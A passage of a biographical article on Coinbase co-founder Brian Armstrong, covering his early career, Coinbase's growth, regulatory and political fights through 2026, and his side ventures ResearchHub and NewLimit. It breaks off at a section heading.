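# Brian Armstrong: from Airbnb engineer to co-founder and chief executive of Coinbase

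## Education, early jobs and the founding of Coinbase, 2001 to 2012

Brian Armstrong (born 1983) is an American software engineer who co-founded Coinbase in 2012 and still runs it. Customers use Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, to buy, sell and store bitcoin and other digital money. Armstrong expects AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) to become heavy users of crypto, and he discussed this with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund in NBIM's *HIGHLIGHTS*. People interested in AI and finance follow him because of this prediction and because Coinbase would profit if it came true.

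### Rice, Deloitte and Buenos Aires

Armstrong grew up in San Jose, California, where his mother worked as a programmer at IBM. He studied economics and computer science at Rice University in Houston and stayed on for a master's in computer science. The Milken Institute credits him with one bachelor's degree in two subjects, while his own website lists two bachelor's degrees and the master's, without dates. Other sources usually give 2005 for the undergraduate work and 2006 for the master's.

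At Rice he also started a tutoring business, which became UniversityTutor, an online directory of tutors. He told Eric Ries in *Out of the Crisis #26* that the business had great trouble paying contractors in different places. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Coinbase Founder and CEO Brian Armstrong*, he recalled that an internship at IBM put him off writing software inside a big company. He then worked at Deloitte as an enterprise risk consultant before returning to the tutoring site, which barely paid his rent. Around this time he self-published *Start Breaking Free*, a book on becoming an entrepreneur, and he has since admitted that he did things in the wrong order. UniversityTutor was acquired in 2014, two years after Coinbase was founded.

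Armstrong says that when he lived in Buenos Aires he was running the tutoring start-up, which he could do from anywhere. His account is preferable to those that have him spending a year there as an employee of an education company. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Brian Armstrong, CEO of Coinbase* (2022), that he was 27 or 28, felt lost, and meant to spend a month in each big South American city. Settling into Buenos Aires, the first one, took so much effort that he stayed. He remembers fire inspectors closing restaurants in the hope of a payoff, and a general feeling that it was unwise to build anything because someone could take it away. He also saw rising prices hurt poor people, who kept their savings in cash, while richer people could buy property or move money abroad.

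Armstrong calls what he saw in Argentina hyperinflation. The term usually means prices rising by more than 50 per cent a month, which Argentina had last experienced around 1990. The inflation he lived with was high but far slower. He has also said that he understood the larger meaning of the year in hindsight. *The Dip*, a short book by Seth Godin, led him to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. It prompted him to list his interests, which included martial arts and property investing, and ask which he would still want to pursue in ten years. His only answer was technology start-ups.

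### Airbnb and the Bitcoin paper

Armstrong joined Airbnb, the home-rental site, in 2011, according to Bloomberg News' *Crypto boom vaults Coinbase founder into ranks of mega-rich* (2021). He worked on fraud prevention and saw the company struggle to pay hosts in about 190 countries. His favourite example is Uruguay, where Airbnb wanted to use a local payment firm. The firm's technical documents did not give the exchange rate or the fees, and its staff did not know them when Airbnb telephoned. Airbnb therefore sent $100 through the system and asked somebody in Uruguay how much had arrived.

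At one point Airbnb also had to drop its hosts in Cuba, because American companies could not do business with Cuban citizens. Armstrong cites this and the Uruguay story together as evidence of a financial system that holds back innovation. The two problems are different, though, because better software might fix the one in Uruguay, while sanctions apply to an American company whatever kind of money it uses.

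Armstrong had probably read about bitcoin before he joined Airbnb. In several interviews he has said he first read the Bitcoin white paper in December 2010, while at his parents' house for the holidays. Roberts (2018), in *Coinbase Wants To Be Too Big To Fail*, gives the date as Christmas 2009, but Armstrong's own date is the better one to use. Armstrong has also said he already worked at Airbnb at the time, which does not fit a 2011 start.

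Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto had published the paper in 2008. A digital coin that could be copied like a digital photo would be worthless, since its owner could spend it again and again. Banks prevent this by keeping the authoritative list of who has what. In the paper, Nakamoto proposed that a network of computers keep one shared list instead, with nobody in charge. To add a batch of payments, a computer must first use processing power to solve a puzzle ("proof of work"), and the others accept the valid version of the list with the most work behind it. Anyone who wanted to erase an old payment would have to redo all the work done since, faster than the rest of the network could add to it.

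Although Armstrong had two relevant degrees, he had to read the Bitcoin white paper four or five times to understand it. He compared Bitcoin to the internet, a common standard that no country owned, but for moving value instead of information. He told Ries that people would trust "the laws of math instead of the laws of men". He worried that governments would shut Bitcoin down or that somebody would find a flaw in the cryptography. For months he went to bitcoin meetups around the Bay Area. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that about half the crowd had computer science doctorates and the other half were more or less anarchists.

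### Keys, wallets and a sample payment

Bitcoin is the money that the shared list records. Each entry on the list belongs to an address, a string of characters that works roughly like an account number. Each address has a private key, a secret number that lets anyone who holds it spend the funds at that address. A crypto wallet is software, or a service, that holds private keys and signs transactions with them.

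Suppose Ana has 1 bitcoin and owes Ben 0.2. Ben gives her his address. Ana's wallet writes a short message that assigns 0.2 to Ben's address and returns the remaining 0.8, less a small fee, to Ana. It uses her private key to compute a signature for the message, then sends both to the network. Every computer on the network can check the signature against a matching public key without seeing the private one. If somebody changes 0.2 to 0.3 along the way, the check fails. Once the payment is on the list, spending the 0.2 requires Ben's private key.

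No one asks for Ana's name, and no one can refund her if she mistypes the address. A thief who copies her key can do everything she can do. If she loses the key, the money stays on the list, but no one can ever move it.

An exchange is a business that lets customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies, often holding the keys for them. It keeps a list of offers, and a trade happens when a buyer will pay at least the lowest price a seller will accept. Because bitcoin's price swings widely, other developers later created stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Armstrong promotes one called USDC. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require financial firms to check who their customers are, which is hard to reconcile with a system in which people can pay each other without giving their names.

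### From Bitbank to Coinbase

In 2011 a bitcoin user typically ran a desktop program that downloaded the entire list of transactions. Armstrong and a friend tried to do the same on an Android phone, but on launch day he realised that they had built it wrong, because even on Wi-Fi the phone needed hours to catch up with the network. He told the investor Garry Tan about it in Initialized's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong on Cryptocurrency and the Future of Decentralization* (2021). Hardly anyone runs a mail server at home, because services like Gmail do it for them. Armstrong thought somebody would offer a similar service for bitcoin, which would keep the keys on its own servers and handle security and backups.

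He wrote that version on nights and weekends while still at Airbnb. Most of the friends he told suspected a scam. Those who understood bitcoin objected that a service storing everybody's coins would get hacked, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Brian Armstrong*. He labelled the service a beta and told people not to put real money in it.

In March 2012 Armstrong posted on Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up programme Y Combinator, under a title inviting strangers to apply with him "in the next 3 days and change the world". In the post, quoted in Canellis's *Bitbank to Coinbase*, he described a "PayPal for bitcoin" named Bitbank, which let people send coins to an email address. He expected its main use to be undercutting transaction fees, "a tax on every transaction in our economy". In his application, dated 29 March, he estimated that bitcoin had about 100,000 users, according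 to Caldwell's *Coinbase from YC to IPO* (2021).

Armstrong had trouble finding a co-founder. According to *From 0 to $50B*, a profile of the company, he built the working prototype with Ben Reeves, the founder of the wallet service Blockchain.info. The two reportedly split before the Y Combinator programme started. Harj Taggar, then a Y Combinator partner, recalled in Newcomer's *The Golden Ticket* that Armstrong had applied with people he met on Hacker News, that the application had "a lot of red flags", and that none of the partners really knew what bitcoin was. Tan, also a partner, still gave it the highest possible score, which guaranteed an interview. Paul Graham, the programme's co-founder, took about ten minutes to conclude that the company had a very small chance of becoming gigantic.

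Armstrong went through Y Combinator's summer 2012 session alone. The $150,000 that came with it was from the Start Fund, a separate pool of money from outside investors, though he usually describes it as Y Combinator's cheque. The money gave him the confidence to leave Airbnb. During the programme he renamed the company Coinbase. The day after Demo Day in August, when the start-ups present to investors, he told one investor that he had $320,000 committed and would close the round at $1 million, but he raised about $600,000.

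Demand was less clear than the pitch suggested. Caldwell reports that sign-ups grew by 20 per cent a day during one week in August. Armstrong recalls that a couple of hundred people signed up after he posted the service online and almost none came back. Both can be true, since people can sign up and never return. He emailed a handful of the people who had left and got some of them on the phone. One said he liked the app but had no bitcoin to put in it. To get any, he would have had to wire money to Mt. Gox, an exchange in Japan. Armstrong asked whether he would have used a "buy" button, and the man said he probably would have.

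Fred Ehrsam arrived at about this point. Armstrong had by then approached somewhere between 50 and 100 possible co-founders. Ehrsam, a currency trader who had worked at Goldman Sachs and was still in his early twenties, came across the prototype online and wrote to him cold. They agreed to work on something together for a week, and then ran the company out of a two-bedroom apartment in San Francisco. (Ehrsam gave up his daily role in January 2017 but planned to stay on the board, Fortune (2017) reported.)

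The button itself was easy to build, but to make it work Armstrong needed a bank willing to connect Coinbase to the network that moves money between American bank accounts. He had to persuade the bank that he could keep out money launderers. He also had to expect people to use stolen account details, a problem his work at Airbnb had prepared him for. CoinDesk's *Coinbase, Before It Was Inevitable* dates the bank link to October 2012, while Armstrong remembers it as late 2012 or early 2013. The number of users grew every week from then on.

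That growth nearly used up the company's cash. When a customer clicked "buy", Coinbase had to get the bitcoin immediately at the current price, but the customer's dollars took two or three business days to arrive. Armstrong told Ries that about $500,000 of the roughly $600,000 he had raised was soon tied up while waiting for these payments, and that he had to either switch off purchases or find more investors.

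### Holding the keys for customers

In 2012, Coinbase customers logged in with a password and Coinbase signed their transactions, so a customer who broke a phone lost nothing. But customers did not hold the bitcoin themselves, as Ana does in the example above. They had a claim on a small company in San Francisco, the kind of intermediary Nakamoto had designed bitcoin to do without, and had to trust it not to be robbed, go bankrupt or steal.

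Armstrong announced Coinbase on Hacker News on 29 June 2012 under his user name, barmstrong (2012), in *Coinbase (YC S12) seeks to bring Bitcoin to the masses*. Readers immediately saw the risk that customers could lose their coins. One replied with a four-step business plan: open a central bitcoin store, offer no protection against loss, "get hacked", profit. The commenter put "get hacked" in quotation marks because the owners of such sites could take the coins themselves and blame an intruder. Commenters also brought up MyBitcoin and Bitcoinica, two services that had already lost customers' money.

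Somebody asked why this was any worse than a bank, which can also be robbed. Someone pointed out in reply that a bank robber can take only the cash on hand, perhaps a tenth of deposits, because the rest is out on loan. A bitcoin store that makes no loans has all its deposits in a form that a thief can move in minutes, and it has no government deposit insurance.

Armstrong replied that Coinbase encrypted the private keys in its database and offered two-step logins, and that it would move most of the coins into "cold storage", with their keys kept offline, as deposits grew. He acknowledged that he was interested in insurance but had not pursued it. He expected more scrutiny once the company sought a licence to transmit money, and he told readers not to take Coinbase on trust, which it would have to earn "over many years". After working out that Coinbase needed only 13 per cent of its coins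 online in an average week, he carried out the cold storage plan by putting the keys to the other 87 per cent on three thumb drives and taking them to a safety deposit box at a bank.

That limits what an outside hacker can take, but it does not protect customers from a dishonest or insolvent company. One commenter had proposed guarding against dishonesty, though not insolvency, by encrypting each customer's keys with that customer's password, so that Coinbase itself could not spend the coins while the customer was logged out. Others objected that people forget passwords, and that an intruder who controlled the site could record them as customers typed. The first objection was probably decisive, because the service's selling point was that it spared beginners from managing keys.

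Another criticism concerned identity. Many early bitcoin users wanted to stay anonymous, as Nakamoto had, but a company that moved money through American banks had to know its customers' names. In an early Hacker News post, Armstrong guessed that anonymity "may not be as important to the masses", but said he was not sure. He put his own real name on the website and linked it to his professional history because he thought nobody would give their bank details to an anonymous founder. He also told Tan that he had friends and family in the United States and did not want to spend his life on the run.

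Ten years later, Stratechery's interviewer asked Armstrong whether it reflected badly on crypto that a company could stand out just by being legitimate. Armstrong did not think so. He said every industry has a most trusted brand and gave PayPal in the early days of the internet as an example, though he admitted that crypto had attracted more fraudsters than he would like. In the same interview he said that open-source code and self-custody, where people keep their own keys instead of leaving them with a company, could protect customers better than regulated intermediaries do.

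## Coinbase goes public and enters politics, 2013 to 2026

### Venture money and trading fees

In May 2013 the New York investment firm Union Square Ventures led a $5 million investment in Coinbase. The money ended a cash shortage that had nearly forced Armstrong to switch off purchases. Andreessen Horowitz, a larger Californian firm, led a $25 million round that December. In January 2015 Coinbase raised $75 million from a group that included the New York Stock Exchange.

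The price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,000 in January 2017, the month Ehrsam stopped working at Coinbase day to day, to nearly $20,000 that December. Ehrsam kept his board seat and in 2018 co-founded Paradigm, a crypto investment firm. That October, Tiger Global led a $300 million funding round that valued Coinbase at $8 billion, five times its August 2017 valuation, even though bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value since its peak.

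Coinbase earned nearly all its money in these years from trading fees, and a fee is mostly a percentage of what the customer trades. At 1 per cent, someone buying one bitcoin pays $100 when the price is $10,000 and $600 when it is $60,000, for the same service. Rising prices also attract newcomers and tempt existing customers to trade more, so revenue tends to climb faster than prices do, and to fall faster. The totals in the company's annual filings swing accordingly:

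| Year | Total revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $30 million loss |
| 2020 | $1.3 billion | $322 million profit |
| 2021 | $7.8 billion | $3.6 billion profit |
| 2022 | $3.2 billion | $2.6 billion loss |
| 2023 | $3.1 billion | $95 million profit |
| 2024 | $6.6 billion | $2.6 billion profit |

Armstrong laid off 18 per cent of his staff in June 2022, admitting that he had hired too quickly, and cut about 950 more jobs the following January. He also wanted steadier income, and got some from USDC, a stablecoin that Coinbase launched with the payments company Circle in 2018. Circle holds cash and short-term government debt to back the tokens, and shares the interest with Coinbase. This income depends on interest rates and on how much USDC people hold, so it can continue when trading slows.

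### The "mission focused" post

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, employees asked Armstrong at a staff meeting whether he would publicly support Black Lives Matter. He avoided the question, and some of them walked out. He posted a message of support on Twitter soon afterwards, but evidently did not want to repeat the experience.

On 27 September he published a post describing Coinbase as a "mission focused" company. He asked employees not to debate political causes or candidates at work unless they related to the company's mission, and not to expect Coinbase to champion their personal beliefs in public. He argued that Google and Facebook had lost a lot of productivity to internal fights, and that people who disagreed about other things could still unite around crypto. Anyone who did not want to work this way could leave with six months of health insurance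 and four months' pay, or six months' pay after three years at the company. About 60 people, or 5 per cent of the staff, accepted.

Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, objected that bitcoin was itself a form of activism against an exclusionary financial system, so Coinbase should at least acknowledge the social problems its customers faced. This was a good objection, since Armstrong traces his own interest in crypto to corruption and inflation in Argentina. But Armstrong had a partial answer, because his post made an exception for politics that concerned crypto. Coinbase might take a position on a crypto bill, but normally not on health care or education.

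Other critics thought a ban on political talk would make it harder for employees to complain about their own treatment. In November 2020 The New York Times reported that 15 Black employees, about three-quarters of the Black staff at the time, had left in late 2018 and early 2019, and that at least 11 of them had told managers or the personnel department about racist or discriminatory treatment. Coinbase replied that it had received three formal complaints and found no wrongdoing. Armstrong had pointed out that employees from under-represented groups did not take the severance offer at a disproportionate rate, but the 15 had left well before he made that offer. A year later he called the policy one of the most positive changes he had made at the company.

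### The direct listing of April 2021

Armstrong chose to take Coinbase public through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without the company selling new ones through underwriters. In an ordinary flotation, a company sells new shares to investment banks at an agreed offer price, and the banks resell them to chosen investors. Existing shareholders usually promise not to sell for about six months.

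Coinbase first registered about 115 million existing shares with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) so that their holders could sell them to the public. On the evening of 13 April 2021, Nasdaq published a reference price of $250 a share, which its rules require as a starting point for the market. Nobody could buy shares at that price, and private buyers had paid an average of about $344 a share earlier that year.

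The next morning Nasdaq collected buy and sell orders and set the opening price at $381, the price at which the most shares would change hands. The shares rose to nearly $430 before closing at $328.28, which valued Coinbase at about $86 billion, counting employees' stock options and similar rights. Many news outlets reported in their headlines a 31 per cent gain, measured from the reference price, but the shares closed 14 per cent below their opening price.

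The money from these trades went to the sellers, not to Coinbase. Armstrong sold about 750,000 shares that day for $292 million.

According to the listing prospectus, Armstrong held about a fifth of the company and slightly more than a fifth of the votes. The public bought Class A shares, with one vote each, while founders and early investors held Class B shares, with 20. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so a sale of 10 million Class B shares would usually eliminate 190 million votes. Armstrong's share of the votes could therefore grow as other early holders sold, even if he bought no more shares.

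### The SEC case

The listing did not settle whether the tokens Coinbase sold were securities. The first public clash with the SEC came in September 2021, when Armstrong revealed that the agency had threatened to sue over Lend, a planned service that would have paid customers 4 per cent a year on their USDC. He accused the agency of "sketchy" behaviour and then dropped the product.

The SEC sued Coinbase over its main business on 6 June 2023. It relied on a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which an arrangement is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The SEC named 13 tokens on Coinbase that it said met the test. If it was right, Coinbase had been running an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency (a firm that completes trades) without registering as any of them. The SEC also objected to Coinbase's staking programme, in which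 customers commit tokens to help run a network and earn rewards.

Coinbase's lawyers answered that someone who buys a token from a stranger on an exchange has no contract with the token's developers and no claim on their profits. The company also complained that the SEC had let it go public with much the same business, then refused its request for rules written for crypto. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed a claim about Coinbase's self-custody wallet software but let the rest of the case go ahead. She was not persuaded by Coinbase's main argument, and found that the SEC had plausibly described transactions of a kind that courts had treated as securities for decades.

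On 27 February 2025, five weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the SEC dropped the case for good. It said it did so to reform its approach to crypto, not because of the merits of its claims. Coinbase got the outcome it wanted, but no court ruled in its favour on the central question. The timing looked bad because Coinbase had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The SEC was also dropping cases against other crypto companies, which is evidence against a special favour for Coinbase but fits the complaint that the industry as a whole had bought a friendlier regulator.

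### Fairshake and the Ohio Senate race

While the SEC case was in court, Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto, a campaign group that grades politicians on their attitude to the industry. It also gave more than $45 million for the 2024 elections to Fairshake, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto company Ripple were Fairshake's three main funders.

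Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee and had criticised crypto for years. Their advertisements promoted his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and hardly mentioned crypto. Moreno won by less than four percentage points. Brown did far better than his party's presidential candidate, but Trump won the state by about 11 points, so Brown might have lost even without the crypto spending. Other politicians still had reason to take the result as a warning.

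The advertisements are probably the weakest part of the industry's case for itself, because a committee that believed voters wanted crypto-friendly laws could have campaigned on them. The spending also blurred the line Armstrong had drawn in 2020 between crypto and other politics, since a senator elected with crypto money also votes on health care and education.

In a 2024 legal complaint, the consumer group Public Citizen and the writer Molly White argued that Coinbase had broken the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, because it had an agreement to handle crypto for the US Marshals Service. Coinbase denied that the ban applied to it.

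Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, reports that the crypto industry had spent $206 million on the 2026 midterm elections by mid-September, more than any other corporate interest and up from $133 million on congressional races in the previous cycle. She doubts that the money has as much influence as politicians fear, because the industry mostly backs candidates who would win anyway. If she is right, a high success rate among those candidates is weak evidence that the money affected the results.

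### The CLARITY Act

The industry most wanted a law that would survive a change of president. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in contracts on commodities such as wheat and oil. The CFTC would get the larger share. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that critics saw this as a way to escape heavy scrutiny, because the CFTC is a far smaller agency. Industry executives denied that motive.

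The House of Representatives passed a version of the bill in 2025. On 14 January 2026, the day before the Senate Banking Committee was due to work through its own draft, Armstrong announced on X that Coinbase could not support the text. He wrote that he would rather have no bill than a bad one. He objected that the draft would in effect ban tokenised shares (crypto tokens that represent company stock), give the government too much access to people's financial records, and weaken the CFTC. He also objected to proposed amendments that could end the rewards Coinbase pays customers for holding stablecoins. The committee postponed its session within hours.

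The dispute over rewards stemmed from the GENIUS Act, the 2025 law regulating stablecoins. The law barred companies that issue stablecoins from paying interest on them, but exchanges that held the coins for customers could still offer rewards. Banks called this a loophole and warned that customers would move their deposits into stablecoins, leaving local banks with less to lend. Armstrong accused the banks of trying to get rid of a competitor.

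Both sides were defending their own income. *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that customers held an average of $22 billion of USDC on Coinbase in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 per cent of all USDC, and that stablecoins brought the company $307 million in those three months. This stablecoin income was a quarter of Coinbase's revenue. A ban on rewards would have given customers less reason to keep USDC on Coinbase, though that does not make Armstrong's argument about competition wrong.

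Armstrong later supported a revised version of the bill, and Coinbase was lobbying for it again by the time it reached the full Senate. The company's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that "whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated".

On 15 September 2026 a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched to "no" only as a procedural matter, Davis-Diver reports, while the other three were worried about lending by community banks. Democrats objected that the bill's ethics rules were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*. Trump and his family had gone into the crypto business,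 and he would appoint the regulators.

Davis-Diver sees the vote as proof that voters' anger about corruption had overcome the industry's money. The Democrats' unanimity supports her view. Even the most pro-crypto Democrats and Jon Ossoff, who was defending a seat in a closely divided state, voted with their party despite the threat that the industry would spend against them as it had in Ohio. She also says crypto has no legitimate uses, but that claim is much harder to defend, and the senators were not voting on it.

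Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who leads the Senate's subcommittee on digital assets, accused the Democrats of rejecting rules to protect customers' funds. But the vote was only on whether to begin considering the bill, and the Senate did not vote separately on those rules, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) reports that in November Lummis was still arguing that the text closed a loophole Democrats had complained about. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new one.

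### Results in late 2026

Coinbase reported a net profit of $718.7 million for the third quarter of 2026, mostly because the crypto it owns as an investment rose in price. The company must count such price changes as profit or loss even if it sells nothing. The gains came to about $715 million, and without them and the related tax, the profit was $77.7 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, falling crypto prices had reduced its results under the same rule. Coinbase made a net loss of $34.9 million over the first nine months, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Чистый убыток биржи Coinbase в III квартале составил $34,888 млн* (2026), whose headline wrongly gives that as the third-quarter result. Coinbase must therefore have lost about $754 million in the first half.

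Total revenue was $1.22 billion, 35 per cent less than a year before, and trading revenue fell 44 per cent to $590 million. The price of crypto was only part of the problem; 24/7 Wall St. blames the lowest volatility in years, since people trade less when prices barely move. Coinbase's share of crypto trading had still risen for four consecutive quarters, to 10.7 per cent. Subscriptions and services, which include the stablecoin income, brought in $570 million, or about 49 per cent of net revenue. Coinbase therefore depended much less on trading fees than it had in 2020, partly because Armstrong had found other income and partly because the fees had shrunk.

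品傳媒 describes the start of the fourth quarter as weak, with about $165 million of trading revenue by 25 October. That is about $6.6 million a day, slightly more than in the third quarter. Coinbase shares had already lost about 29 per cent in 2026 when the results came out, and they fell about 12 per cent more after the market opened on 30 October. Technology shares in general did badly that day, and thieves had just taken $6.3 billion from the rival exchange Binance. Bitcoin stood at about $76,800, higher than on the day Coinbase listed, but Coinbase shares were worth far less than their first-day close of $328.28.

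Coinbase had about $8.6 billion in cash at the end of September. It uses some of its spare money to buy back its own shares, so that each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Its board approved up to $1 billion of these buybacks in October 2024.

### The federal trust charter

Coinbase also sought a federal charter for a trust company, a firm that looks after other people's assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave preliminary approval on 2 April 2026, and its letter, *Corporate Decision #1370* (2026), sets out the terms. Coinbase National Trust Company will hold crypto mainly for institutions such as investment funds. Over three years it will take over the work of a Coinbase subsidiary regulated by New York State. It must keep at least $60 million of capital, at least half of it in assets it can sell quickly, and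 enough on top of that to cover 180 days of expenses.

"We're not becoming a bank, it's a trust company," Armstrong wrote that day in a post reproduced in Bankless' *Coinbase granted conditional OCC national trust bank charter*. The OCC calls it a national trust bank, but Armstrong was right in the everyday sense of "bank", because the trust company will have no government deposit insurance and, under the OCC's conditions, may not combine ordinary deposit accounts with commercial lending.

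Two banking trade groups and three community groups had commented on the application. Most disputed the OCC's power to charter such a company, and three brought up past enforcement actions against other parts of Coinbase. (In January 2023, for example, Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator over weak checks on customers and suspicious transactions.) The OCC answered that Congress had confirmed in 1978 that it could charter trust companies, and that the link between the old cases and the new company was too weak to justify a refusal. It preferred to address the matter through supervision.

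One commenter raised problems with issuing stablecoins, which the OCC dismissed as irrelevant because the company had not proposed to issue any. But on the day of the approval, Coinbase executive Greg Tusar said that a full charter could open a path to issuing stablecoins and tokenised securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says It Wins Conditional US Approval for Trust Charter* (2026). For its first three years, the company will need the OCC's written consent before it changes its business significantly, so the same objections could come up again if it seeks to issue stablecoins.

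Tusar also said that "the right path for crypto is through the system", as quoted in American Banker's *Coinbase receives conditional approval for OCC trust charter*, whereas Nakamoto had wanted to bypass that system. Dent (2026) reported on 9 November 2026, in *Coinbase receives approval to become a chartered trust bank*, that the OCC had approved the charter. The approval will change little for ordinary customers, who still lack the deposit insurance that Hacker News readers asked about in 2012.

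## ResearchHub, NewLimit and the Base network, 2018 to 2026

### GiveCrypto

Coinbase made Armstrong rich, and from 2018 he put money and time into projects outside its main business. He began with GiveCrypto, a charity that gave cryptocurrency to poor people and let them spend it as they liked. BreakerMag reported that he raised $4 million in donations and hired Joe Waltman, from the technology industry, to work out how to spend it. Waltman started with a $1,000 trial. He said one of the projects he found could feed about 600 children for a month on $100, and he promised to support it for as long as GiveCrypto existed.

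Armstrong expected distribution to be the hardest part, because he had learned at Coinbase how people game a system. He told Fortune (2018) that he would run small trials first. Later, "crypto ambassadors" would find people in need and teach them to use a wallet.

Coinbase eventually absorbed GiveCrypto and closed it in December 2023. The company admitted in *Winding Down GiveCrypto* that unconditional payments alone had not produced lasting change. Recipients "returned to the same baseline" when the money stopped, according to a passage quoted in crypto.news' *Coinbase ends GiveCrypto initiative, prompting crypto charity scrutiny*. Coinbase gave the remaining funds to Brink, which pays bitcoin developers, and GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash without conditions. The second choice is odd, since Coinbase had just concluded that such payments were not enough on their own.

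### ResearchHub

Armstrong co-founded ResearchHub, a website for sharing, reviewing and funding scientific work, with Patrick Joyce in 2020. He wanted scientists to collaborate as openly as programmers do on GitHub, the site where many of them share code. His complaint about scientific publishing has several parts, which ResearchHub lists on its website: papers take years to come out, journals charge people to read them, peer reviewers work for nothing, and the grant system is "broken". (Peer reviewers are the scientists who check a paper before a journal accepts it.)

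Much of the site's work concerns preprints, papers that scientists put online before a journal has reviewed them. Anyone can read and discuss them on ResearchHub. The site's *Earn ResearchCoin for peer-reviewing papers* describes its paid reviews. ResearchHub lists papers and proposals that need a reviewer, each with a reward and a deadline. A scientist picks one in their field and submits a structured review. Either the author who asked for the review or ResearchHub's editors then check it, and the reviewer gets $150 if it passes. The process takes about ten days, while a journal can take months. Scientists can also post plans for experiments and raise money for them.

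ResearchHub pays in ResearchCoin, a crypto token that Armstrong and others described in a white paper in July 2020. Users can use it to tip each other, fund research or vote on the site's decisions. People who hold the token earn credits they can spend on funding science, according to ResearchHub. The token is meant to make researchers part-owners of the site, but reviewers who keep it are also exposed to changes in its price.

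The ResearchHub Foundation (2025) reported in September 2025 that it had paid reviewers more than $890,000 for 9,010 reviews. That averages about $99 each, so either the rate used to be lower or some reviews earned nothing. ResearchHub also claims over 100,000 researchers and readers and more than $1.5 million in research funding. These numbers are respectable for a start-up but tiny compared with the millions of papers that journals publish every year.

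Paying for reviews can distort them. A flat fee rewards a reviewer who writes many adequate reviews over one who spends a week finding the error in a single paper. Authors who judge the reviews of their own papers may also prefer favorable ones. Tips, meanwhile, go to posts that attract attention. Blockworks' *Do science, earn crypto* gives the example of a post about whether different types of music make lettuce grow faster. It collected nearly 123,000 ResearchCoin, then worth $21,600, for two planned studies, much of it from Joyce and other ResearchHub employees.

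ResearchHub's main safeguard is the check before payment. When it raised $5 million from investors, it also said it hoped to adjust the rewards over time so that they reached the best minds "in a reliable, evidence-based fashion", according to Coinspeaker's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong's ResearchHub Completes $5M Series A Funding Round*. A member of the foundation told Blockworks that paying reviewers made reviews drastically faster, but that they were waiting for more data. To answer the objection, ResearchHub would need to show that its reviewers catch as many mistakes as unpaid ones, not just that they work faster.

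Coinbase listed ResearchCoin in September 2025, when Armstrong was both the exchange's chief executive and a holder of the coin. In a post about a possible listing, he had urged buyers to be cautious and promised not to sell any of his own ResearchCoin for at least four years. The promise ruled out a quick profit, but he still had a conflict of interest because the listing could raise the value of the coins he kept.

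### NewLimit

After Coinbase went public in April 2021, Armstrong looked for something to invest in outside software and settled on ageing. He and Blake Byers, a bioengineer and former partner at Google's venture capital firm, held a series of dinners for people in biotechnology. There they met the computational biologist Jacob Kimmel and the machine learning researcher Gregory Johnson, according to Contrary Research, part of an investment firm. Contrary counts all four as founders of NewLimit, while the company names only Armstrong, Byers and Kimmel. Johnson has since left.

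NewLimit was announced in December 2021 with $105 million from its founders, although Armstrong's website gives 2022 as the founding year. Republic World's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong announces new startup 'NewLimit' to reverse ageing process* reproduces a tweet in which Armstrong described his role as board member and investor. Kimmel is the chief executive and directs the research.

#### Resetting a cell's age

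Almost every cell in a person's body contains the same DNA. A liver cell differs from a nerve cell because it uses different genes. Chemical marks on the DNA and the proteins around it, called epigenetic marks, help control which genes a cell uses. These marks degrade with age, as NewLimit's *January // February 2026 Progress Update* (2026) explains, and the cell starts to use its genes differently. An old liver cell is worse at repairing damage and at processing what the body eats and drinks.

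Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that four of them could turn an ordinary adult cell into something like an embryonic stem cell, which can develop into any type of tissue. The change makes the cell young but also erases its type. A liver made of stem cells would not work, and such cells can form tumours.

In partial reprogramming, researchers try to restore a younger pattern of gene use in a liver cell while keeping it a liver cell. They supply transcription factors for a short time or choose gentler ones. NewLimit is looking for its own sets of factors instead of using Yamanaka's. It delivers them as mRNA, the temporary instructions from which a cell makes proteins, inside tiny fat particles like those in some COVID-19 vaccines. Liver cells absorb the particles and make the factors until the mRNA breaks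 down. NewLimit hopes that the restored marks will outlast the drug.

#### Choosing what to test

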